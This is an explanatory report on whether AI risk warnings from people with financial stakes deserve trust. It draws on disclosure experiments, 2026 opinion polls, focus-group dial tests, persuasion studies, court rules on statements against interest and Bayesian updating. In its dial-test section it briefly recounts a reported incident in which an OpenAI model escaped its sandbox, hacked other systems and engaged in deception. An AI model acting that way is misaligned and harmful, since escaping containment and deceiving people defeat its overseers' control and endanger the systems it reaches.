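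Advisers may have exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) looked for this motive and for moral licensing, in which an adviser who has warned the listener feels freer to mislead. According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), the evidence for licensing was strong, because participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence on exaggeration was more mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared a suspicious listener would ignore it. The main study used house prices in Pittsburgh instead of coins, and disclosure again left the estimators worse off.

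Listeners correct too little partly because they don't know enough. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, points out that a listener would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money and how such temptation distorts advice. Most people picture deliberate corruption, although research suggests that the distortion is more often unconscious. They may therefore confuse bias with dishonesty and not consider bias once they decide that an adviser seems honest. People also tend to exempt their own advisers. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies influence doctors in general, but few can imagine it of their own doctor.

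Another reason is that a number people have just considered can influence their later estimates, even if they know it is irrelevant. In an experiment that Cain recounts, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and considered whether Attila the Hun had been defeated in Europe before or after that year. When they then guessed the actual year, their guesses leaned toward the one made from their phone number, which everybody knew was irrelevant. A biased expert's estimate can surely have the same effect. A listener who hears that the chance of human extinction is 20% is likely to keep using that figure as a starting point even after deciding that the person who gave it is unreliable. The same is true of an estimate of one in a million from somebody with shares in an AI company.

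Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the participant picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants complied if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Participants who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down because a refusal now looked like an accusation. Compliance fell considerably when the disclosure came secretly from a third party, and when participants could decide in private or had time to cool off.

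This last effect probably matters little to somebody reading a warning about AI, who can ignore it without offending anyone. It could matter to a senator meeting with a chief executive who has just said that his company would profit from the rules he recommends. The executive may gain from the admission, because listeners sometimes take a disclosure as a sign of honesty, or payments as a sign that the speaker is in demand.

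Practice might teach audiences to correct properly for bias, since one study suggests that people respond better to disclosures after many rounds of feedback. But Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that this is practical in most of life, where bias is hard to spot and chances to learn are few. Audiences can't get repeated feedback on warnings of extinction.

When participants had only one adviser, they took the advice more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict of interest. When they had two, they gave the conflicted adviser less weight, but only if they received both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict and which did not, and could see that the conflicted advice was skewed. People hearing warnings about AI would have trouble meeting these conditions, partly because they would first need to find an informed adviser who has no stake.

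## How the public treats AI warnings from people it distrusts

American polls from 2026 seem to show that AI executives can alarm people who distrust them, although experiments on conflicts of interest suggest this should be hard when people think the executives are out for themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of those leaders had been giving roughly the same warning that month.

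Since 73% and 74% add up to 147%, between 47% and 73% of adults both distrust the leaders and share the worry.

### What pollsters ask when they ask about trust

Some of the puzzle comes from the word "trust", because most pollsters ask whether people trust companies or their leaders to behave well. Ludwig's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that in November, 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group Pew Research Center asked about. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of respondents trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

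Someone could answer no to both questions and still believe what the leaders say. A person who wouldn't trust a chemical company to store its waste safely might believe its manager when she says the waste is poisonous.

*Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) came closest to separating trust in a warning from trust in the person giving it. In March and April, 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. One question cited Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" Slingshot Strategies reports that the warning resonated with many respondents but that a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several mentioned, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. However, respondents didn't have to say whether they believed the warning, so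 the finding that it resonated relies on what some of them volunteered.

People trust researchers outside the companies more. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, whose most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at nonprofits. One in five trusted nobody. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit with an obvious interest in finding that people trust nonprofits.

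But Americans still rate AI scientists below other scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares their views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. AI scientists rated lowest mainly because respondents thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. That is a concern about prudence, which people can have without suspecting scientists of bias or lying.

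Americans don't have much faith in their politicians on AI either. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults think it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet few think either party has an advantage on the issue, and 67% disapprove of how President Trump has handled it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of respondents in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

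### How much concern the polls show

The 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished in early June, 27% said AI was likely to lead to human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their top two issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, similarly found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

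The answers people can choose from also affect survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people take a middle option when they get one. In Pew's survey, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's question about survival had no neutral answer, which may have pushed some undecided people into the "somewhat concerned" group. But all five surveys leaned negative, so question wording doesn't explain the general direction.

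Someone can heavily discount an executive's warning about AI and still be concerned. For example, an executive might put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a listener who thinks he exaggerates to impress investors might lower that to 5%. The listener could still be concerned, just as most people would be about a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing.

### The dial tests of July and August 2026

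Polls can't show how people react when a particular speaker delivers a warning. Focus groups held in summer 2026 appear to show this, and campaigners may well be tempted to rely on them. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a message, so that researchers could follow their reactions line by line.

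Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the first script, which told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox", a sealed-off test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect".

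The tests are weak evidence that executives make poor messengers, even for conservatives alone. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, but focus groups usually have about ten members, so one or two talkative skeptics can change the result for "conservative women". Participants were also not randomly assigned to the scripts. One set of sessions took place in July and the other in August, and the people in them may have differed in ways unrelated to the script.

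The script also changed in other ways between rounds. The second version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which gave participants a familiar reference point. They mentioned *2001*, *Terminator* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also dropped the argument that AI is making people dumber, which participants had disliked because users didn't think it was true of themselves. Its replacement, the argument that AI is dehumanizing, scored much better. Participants who have just agreed with one argument may be readier to accept the next.

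Even without these problems, the tests could not have shown whether the speakers' interests were the trouble. Engagious replaced three people's opinions with an event, instead of giving the same warning to somebody with nothing to gain. Conservatives might have been just as unmoved by a retired professor. They might also have objected more to the conclusion than to the speakers, since the script was leading up to regulation and the conservative participants mistrusted bureaucracy.

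Engagious names no client, and there seems to be no public record of who commissioned the tests. The summary presents a narrative supporting safety guardrails as its main result and dismisses the arguments in a rival, optimistic script as weak, so the client was probably someone who wants AI regulation. A campaign that pays for message tests has good reason to want accurate results for its own use, but less reason to publish the disappointing ones.

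In the first round, participants supported the six policies in the script, such as requiring a "kill switch" and reports of worrying incidents, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Persuading people that an executive is sincere may therefore matter less for these policies than campaigners think.

### Why people may distrust the builders and fear the product

One explanation of the Quinnipiac result is that people's fear of AI doesn't come from the executives. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. These everyday harms are far from extinction, but worry about one kind of harm can spread to others. In *Perceptions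 of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had some participants read a short text about how much energy AI uses. Compared with people who read nothing, they became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points on a 200-point scale.

The timing supports this explanation. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll in mid-September as evidence that most Americans were accepting AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. But in the survey the Future of Life Institute published, taken a year before Coxon resigned, half of adults already thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if built without proper safeguards. And 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents in September 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in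 their daily lives, little changed since March. The executives' years of earlier warnings may have contributed to the fear, but September's warnings can't have created most of it.

Another possibility is that people believe the executives' warnings because they sound like confessions. Even people who distrust a tobacco executive would probably believe him if he said that cigarettes kill, because he has no obvious reason to make it up. The reactions to Musk in the Slingshot interviews fit this idea. But it only works if the audience hears the warning as an admission, and many people hear a sales pitch. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former tech executive Steve Dowling calls such warnings "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego". The conservatives in the dial tests don't seem to have heard a confession either, although those tests are weak evidence. Experiments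 on speakers who take unexpected positions test the idea more directly than any poll of AI opinion does.

The explanation that best fits the polls is that people find AI more frightening when they distrust the companies building it. Someone who believes that an airline skimps on maintenance will be more nervous about flying with it. Likewise, someone who thinks AI companies care only about profit has reason to expect them to build something dangerous, even without believing the companies' own warnings. On this view, the 74% and 73% figures are consistent. It would also help explain why 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

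If this is right, people who distrust AI leaders should be more worried than people who trust them, but if distrust mainly makes people discount the warnings, they should be less worried. Quinnipiac's totals can't show which is true, but the Bryson Gillette survey hints at the first. Among adults who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 20% of all adults. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a related pattern in national data from 2023: people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI down or banning the most advanced systems.

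These are correlations, and fear could cause the distrust, because people who are already afraid of a technology tend to think badly of whoever sells it. Knowledge of AI could also influence both. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on what they knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 26% trusted nobody on safety. Among low scorers, 48% called it a good reason, and low scorers as a group trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

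Readers who accept critics' accusations that AI leaders are greedy may therefore stop believing the leaders' predictions but become more afraid of what they are building, which the critics didn't intend.

### Randomized experiments on AI warnings

No published randomized experiment appears to have varied the stake of a person who warns about AI. Claims about how much a funder or a shareholding damages the credibility of such a warning are all extrapolated from research on other subjects.

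In the nearest experiment, Brodeur and colleagues randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist reporting scientists' findings. The fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the group that read nothing averaged about 9. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21 points respectively. The messenger made a difference to only one of the outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

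This suggests that a warning's content can matter far more than who delivers it. But neither messenger had an obvious stake, and the journalist was passing on what scientists had found, so participants had little reason to treat them differently.

Other experiments vary the content of the warning along with the speaker, or vary only the content, so they can't isolate the speaker's effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. Three were by well-known authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If Russell's passage moved more experts than another author's did, the reason could be his standing or a better passage. An early test called *AI X-risk in the News* has the same problem. An item from *The Economist* raised awareness of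 extinction risk by 52% and items from Fox News by around 30%, but the outlets had run different stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, but they compared different narratives rather than different speakers.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Participants would all read the same warning from the same invented researcher, but the information about her finances would differ. One version would say nothing about them, one would say that a safety organization pays her salary, and two would say that she owns shares, which will rise if the public believes her in one version and fall in the other. Participants would estimate the danger before and after reading, and say separately whether they thought she was biased and whether they thought she was lying. With about 400 people per version,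 researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, half the effect that a consulting fee had on students judging claims about foot powder. The experiment would need about 1,600 people, fewer than Brodeur and colleagues recruited.

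## Warnings that go against the speaker's own interest

A statement against interest is one that leaves the speaker worse off if the audience believes it. A tobacco executive makes such a statement by saying that cigarettes kill, as does a car dealer who tells a customer that the engine of a car he is selling is about to fail.

Statements against interest are easy to confuse with surprising statements. A car dealer who has praised Fords for twenty years may surprise customers by recommending a Toyota, but if he earns the same commission on both, he loses nothing when they believe him. His recommendation may still be good evidence about the Toyota, since he presumably had a reason to break the habit. A statement can also harm the speaker without surprising anyone. Cigarette makers print health warnings on their packets, but people generally don't take this as a sign of candor because the law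 requires it.

A warning against the speaker's own interest differs from a warning accompanied by a costly act. An executive who gives away his shares and then warns about his company's product has lost the shares even if nobody listens. If he keeps them, he loses money only if people believe his warning, so an executive who expects to be ignored also expects to lose almost nothing. Resigning in protest is usually a costly act, although what the employee says afterwards may also be against their interest.

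### Experiments with speakers who defy expectations

In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. They used a criminal who argued that prosecutors should have either more power or less. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, reports that he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists this among nine studies in which speakers who took unexpected positions were generally more persuasive than those who took expected ones. Arguing for stronger prosecutors went against the criminal's interest, at least if he expected to face one again. But criminals also know more than most people about how to escape punishment, so listeners may have been responding partly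 to his expertise.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tried to find out what listeners think when a speaker argues against his own interest. Students read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. A quick change might put the company in financial trouble, while a gradual one might permanently ruin the local river. The students then read a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side. In some versions he had previously worked with industry, and in others with environmentalists. His listeners were either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

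Students who knew about the lawyer's past could suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that his experience had skewed his view of the issue. Students who knew about his listeners could suspect a reporting bias, meaning that he was unwilling to tell them what he thought. These roughly match what people in this debate call bias and dishonesty. The lawyer with an environmental past seemed sincere but biased, while the lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere. Both were less persuasive than a lawyer who defied the students' expectations.

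According to Wood, when neither the lawyer's past nor his need for votes explains his position, listeners conclude that the evidence about the river convinced him.

However, neither version strictly tested a statement against the speaker's interest. The lawyer who used to work with industry surprised people, but nothing suggests that he would lose anything if voters believed him. The lawyer who faced the company workers risked losing the votes of those he failed to persuade, whereas an AI executive whose warning lowers the share price loses out when people believe it.

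Wood's own follow-up produced weaker results. 288 students read two interviews with an invented student called Jim H. In the first, Jim was strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, and always took the side that the reader opposed. He defied expectations if, for example, he had supported free speech but then argued for restrictions. A control group read only the second interview, so they had no expectations based on his earlier views.

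Wood concludes that Jim was more persuasive when he defied expectations. One sentence in the results reports the reverse, apparently by mistake, since the discussion and the ratings of Jim's bias fit Wood's conclusion. But the difference among the three groups was not statistically significant, and whether Jim met or defied expectations, he was not reliably more or less persuasive than when students knew nothing about him. The experiment therefore can't show whether a speaker who defies expectations gains credibility or only avoids the usual loss of it.

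Earlier results were mixed too. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. Few of the early experiments checked what listeners had expected the speaker to say, so some may have failed because listeners had no expectation.

Wood also found that students remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he defied expectations. They seem to have taken his unexpected position as a sign that he was right, and so paid less attention to his reasons. Few of them considered the subject important. But in a 1975 experiment about the job market that students would soon enter and the spread of venereal disease, people remembered more of the arguments when the speaker's position was unexpected. Someone who cares little about AI might accept an executive's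 confession without examining it, while someone whose job depends on AI might listen more closely.

Students also guessed that Jim's private opinion was more moderate when he argued against his own outlook than when his argument matched it. A strongly worded message worked about as well as a mild one, although Wood had expected students to reject any position very far from their own, whoever took it. This is weak evidence about warnings of human extinction, because the strong version only replaced "possibly" with "definitely".

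### Newspapers that endorse the other side

Students in these experiments learned about a stranger's leanings a few minutes before reading the argument. Newspaper readers may have known their paper's leanings for years, so they should be better at noticing when it takes an unexpected position.

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. They used daily surveys, which asked 32,014 newspaper readers how they meant to vote, to compare people who answered before their paper's endorsement with people who answered after it. They also estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, based on who owned it and which candidate its readers already preferred. For 2000, the estimate was 90% for the *New York Times*, 54% for the *Washington Post* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*.

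Predictable newspaper endorsements had little effect. Knight and Chiang estimate that the *Times* won over fewer than 1% of its readers for Al Gore, and that the *Dallas Morning News* did no better for George W. Bush. The *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* made surprising choices and won over about 3%. According to the formula behind these estimates, a *Times* endorsement of Bush would have moved nine times as many readers as its endorsement of Gore.

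Newspaper readers seem to have corrected almost completely for bias, whereas participants in the experiments on conflicts of interest corrected too little for a bias they knew about. After accounting for how surprising an endorsement was, Knight and Chiang found no sign that endorsements had any further effect. Years of reading the same paper may give people practice that laboratory participants lack.

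However, the effect Knight and Chiang found was only marginally significant when they allowed each newspaper's readers to have their own trend in support over the campaign, and not significant when they estimated a newspaper's leanings from everyone in its area instead of its own readers. The effect was stronger among moderate voters, who are presumably easier to sway. *The Influence of Biased Local Newspaper Endorsements* (2023), which looked at races for governor and the Senate, found that credible endorsements shifted vote shares by about 1.3 percentage points.

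A newspaper that endorses an unexpected candidate may annoy some subscribers, but it loses little when the others believe it. These studies therefore show the effect of surprise, but provide little evidence on whether standing to lose from being believed adds to a speaker's credibility.

### Republicans who contradict their party

In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health reform spread a false rumor that the elderly would have to meet officials to discuss options such as euthanasia. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested whether a correction works better when it comes from someone whose party would gain from the rumor. In May 2010, 1,596 Americans took part in an online experiment. Some read only the rumor, some read it with a correction from medical and retirement associations, and some read both plus a quotation in which either the Republican senator John Isakson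 or the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer debunked the rumor. A control group read nothing.

In the control group, 50% rejected the rumor, compared with 58% of those who read the correction from Isakson, a Republican. But all three corrections raised rejection by roughly ten points compared with reading the rumor alone, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The Republican's advantage was larger among the 876 participants who passed two attention checks, but it was only marginally significant compared with the nonpartisan correction and not significant compared with the Democrat's. A week later, the Republican correction was still ahead, but the differences among the groups were no longer significant.

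Berinsky also asked whether people supported the reform itself. Among careful readers, support was lowest after the Democrat's correction, and significantly lower than after the Republican's. Democrats as well as Republicans responded most to the Republican's correction, so Republicans' trust in their own party would not fully explain the result. This fits the idea that people learn something when a politician speaks against his party. But the study used real quotations from the two politicians, and differences in wording could explain some of the gap.

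The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs ran an experiment on how the source of a correction affects people's views on climate change. Their 1,338 participants read an article in which a Republican senator cast doubt on climate science. For most of them, the article also included a correction, worded almost identically whether it came from scientists, Democrats or Republicans. Benegal and Scruggs report in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) that Republican and independent participants responded best to the Republican correction. The difference was largest in ratings of how serious climate change is, where the Republican correction did up to 15% better than the scientists'. Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat.

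The 15% is the largest difference found, and only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, which leaves fewer than 70 Republicans for each version of the article. A pilot with 970 people had less clear results. Republicans were most convinced by fellow Republicans, but across all participants the scientists were slightly more convincing. The messages in the pilot also differed in wording.

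Benegal and Scruggs offer two explanations for why Republicans who endorse climate science are more persuasive, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. One is that these Republicans may suffer for their position. For example, Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. The other is that people find such a statement surprising. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because endorsing climate science is both risky and unexpected for a Republican.

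Another experiment suggests that a messenger can be effective without speaking against their own interest. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Both Republican and military leaders could make the appeal more effective. Military officials have no obvious interest in denying climate change, so they were probably effective because of their security expertise or because they rarely speak about the environment.

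A comparable event in the AI debate would be David Sacks calling for strict licensing of AI companies, or a well-known safety campaigner saying the risk of extinction is negligible. Either would probably persuade people who ignore the usual messengers, although one experiment suggests the effect could fade within a week.

### What courts do with a confession

Courts have to decide how far to trust statements against interest. American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that another person repeats to prove that it is true, partly because lawyers can't cross-examine the person who made it. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) allows an exception when that person is unavailable and the statement went against their interest. The rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, covers a statement that a reasonable person would have made "only if the person believed it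 to be true" because it so clearly threatened their money, property or legal claims, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution.

When a statement goes against the speaker's own interest, that is better evidence that the speaker is honest than that the statement is correct. A driver who admits that he knew about the drugs in his car is almost certainly right, because he is describing his own knowledge. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone is making a forecast, and he can be sincere and still wrong. His warning is evidence against wishful thinking about his own fortune, but he may still overrate what his company has built.

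Courts also don't always accept such a statement on its own. When a statement offered in a criminal case exposes the speaker to criminal liability, the rule requires other circumstances that clearly support it. The American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* explains that judges must now consider all the circumstances, including any evidence that undermines the statement.

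Most confessions include statements that don't admit guilt, and the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with such statements in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told a federal agent that he was transporting it for Fredel Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial court let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted.

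The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks in a confession that harm the speaker. Harris gave up his only possible defense to a possession charge when he said he knew the suitcases contained cocaine. But naming Williamson as the owner may have helped him, because minor figures in a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders. The Court sent the case back so that a lower court could examine the confession remark by remark.

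Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave the reason in her opinion: "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". A car dealer might volunteer that the radio is broken, which costs him perhaps $50, so that the customer decides he is honest and believes him about the engine. His admission is good evidence that the radio is broken, but almost no evidence that he is telling the truth about the engine.

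Four of the nine justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the police had caught him with the cocaine, so admitting his involvement added little to the evidence against him. She also thought his admissions were too closely tied to his attempt to shift the blame. Context can also make an innocent-sounding statement incriminating. In Justice Antonin Scalia's example, a man says that he bought a handgun and parked a blue Edsel outside a bank, and then that he went in and robbed it. The first part of his statement helps to convict him.

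### "Our product is dangerous, so license our competitors"

The Williamson rule suggests that when an AI company leader says, "Our product is dangerous, so the government should license our competitors," listeners should judge the two halves separately. The first half may deserve extra credit, because the company could lose customers and face lawsuits if people believe it. The second half deserves none, because the company would gain from the licensing. A listener who thinks "he admitted that his own product is dangerous, so he must be right about licensing" is making the mistake that the Court warned against.

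Ginsburg's objection raises doubts about the first half as well. If the danger is the leader's reason for demanding licenses, he needs the audience to believe in it, so confessing to it serves his interest. How much he risks by confessing also depends on what the audience already knows. He would risk a great deal by being the first to reveal that his company's AI agents had attacked outside computers, but less by admitting it after newspapers had reported it. His position would then be closer to that of Harris, whom the police had already caught.

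A warning can be more credible when the speaker follows it with a request that could hurt their own company. Suppose the leader of an AI company says, "Our product is dangerous, so the government should inspect us first and stop us from releasing it if we fail." If the audience accepts both the warning and the request, the company faces delays and might lose a product. The listener still has to ask whether rivals would suffer more, because a rule that costs a rich company $10 million could bankrupt a start-up.

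### When a speaker gains credibility

The experiments and the court's reasoning suggest that a statement against interest makes a speaker more credible only if the audience knows what the speaker's interest is, sees the statement as harming it, and finds no hidden benefit that makes up for the harm.

Audiences often don't know what a speaker's interest is. In Berinsky's experiment, the Republican's advantage was clearer among careful readers, and the others may not have noticed who was speaking. Speakers who stand to lose from their own warnings therefore have good reason to say so. But an audience should also ask how much the speaker stands to lose. An investor who says "I own AI shares and I still want to slow down" might have only 1% of his wealth in those shares.

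Audiences can also disagree about whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest. Almost everybody knows that a Republican who endorses climate science is defying his party, but there is no such agreement about AI executives who warn about AI. Suppose two people think the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and an AI executive tells them it is 20%. One thinks the executive is scaring off customers, so she treats the warning as a statement against interest and raises her estimate to 12%. The other thinks the executive is advertising how powerful his product is and stays at 5%.

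Hidden benefits are the hardest to rule out, because the audience has to think of them first. Isakson contradicted other Republicans, who were attacking health reform, but he was also defending his own work, because he had helped draft the end-of-life care provisions that the rumor distorted. Anyone who knew this had less reason to be impressed by the disagreement. A speaker can also benefit by avoiding something worse, as when a company admits a fault because a regulator is about to publish it.

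A speaker can gain undeserved credibility when a warning only appears to go against his interest. Suppose the founder of an AI company warns that its newest system is unsafe, and the public believes him because it assumes he will lose a fortune if the share price falls. A month later, a newspaper reports that before the warning he had sold his shares and bet on the price falling. His warning might still be true, but it was not against his interest, so it deserves no extra weight for that reason.

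## When discounting an interested speaker is justified

Critics who ask who pays for AI warnings usually have a longer argument in mind and leave part of it unspoken. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The speaker gains if people believe that AI is dangerous.
2. People who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true.
3. So the speaker's warning is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.
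4. So AI is not dangerous.

### From weak evidence to no danger

Whether the speaker gains is a factual question, and often harder to settle than critics suppose, since many people who warn about AI would gain in some ways and lose in others. The claim that people who gain will say the same thing whether or not it is true is a generalization, but a fair one in many fields. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a doctor has good reason to give less weight to a company's favorable report.

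If both claims hold for a particular speaker, the warning is weak evidence. Goldman accepts a version of this step. He thinks a novice is justified in trusting one expert more than another if the novice has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and no other way to choose between them. But this only helps the novice choose between two experts. In disputes about AI, both experts usually have a stake, which Goldman says often happens in court.

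A speaker's interest in a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a roofer tells every homeowner on a street that their roof needs replacing. A homeowner who knows this should ignore him and remain exactly as sure about the roof as before. If the roof is 40 years old and there is a damp patch on the bedroom ceiling, it probably does need replacing.

In *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton treats attacks on a speaker as one of many common patterns of reasoning. Most of these patterns are defeasible, meaning that the conclusion stands only until somebody raises a good enough objection. Each comes with critical questions that help a listener find such an objection. Walton's pattern for arguments from bias supports only the conclusion that a biased speaker is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides. A listener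 might ask what shows that the speaker is biased, or whether the claim depends on the speaker's word at all.

Walton's paper mainly concerns the circumstantial version of the attack, in which a critic points out that a speaker's conduct doesn't fit his advice. For example, a child might answer a father's lecture against smoking by saying that the father smokes. This is a fair criticism of the father, but it isn't evidence about whether smoking damages the lungs. Similarly, a critic who says that AI executives would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings raises a fair question about their sincerity, but the danger could be real whether or not they are sincere.

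A critic can still get from "she is paid to say that" to "AI is not dangerous" by adding a premise. One possible premise is that the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger, perhaps because companies with safe products need the publicity while companies with dangerous ones keep quiet. A warning would then be a reason to worry less, but this is a strong claim about how companies behave, and the critic would have to provide evidence for it. The other possible premise is that nobody without a stake shares the worry, which people can check by asking those who have no stake.

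### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

How much weight a warning deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the effect on a listener:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Mike Oaksford have used the same approach to study how people should treat testimony. In their view, an attack on a speaker can be a good argument if it bears on the speaker's reliability, and its strength depends on how much it affects that reliability.

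Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high enough to call for urgent action. That is different from a 10% chance of catastrophe, since most people would consider a 5% chance of extinction a high risk. She hears a warning from an expert with no stake, who would warn 80% of the time if the risk were high and 20% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

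The table repeats the calculation for an expert who earns money by warning and one who earns money by staying quiet. It assumes that an expert who doesn't warn reassures people instead. The percentages for how often experts warn are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI experts would warn about a danger that didn't exist.

| Expert | Warns if the risk is high | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after a reassurance |
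|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Earns money by warning | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 1% |
| Earns money by staying quiet | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% | 7% |

A warning from the expert who earns money by warning still raises the listener's belief from 10% to 15%. If she had at first taken this expert to be neutral, the warning would have raised her belief to 31%, and a newspaper article about the expert's funding should then lower it to 15%. The funding justifies that large discount, but it can't justify a belief below 10%, because even an expert who always warned, whatever the facts, would leave her belief at 10%.

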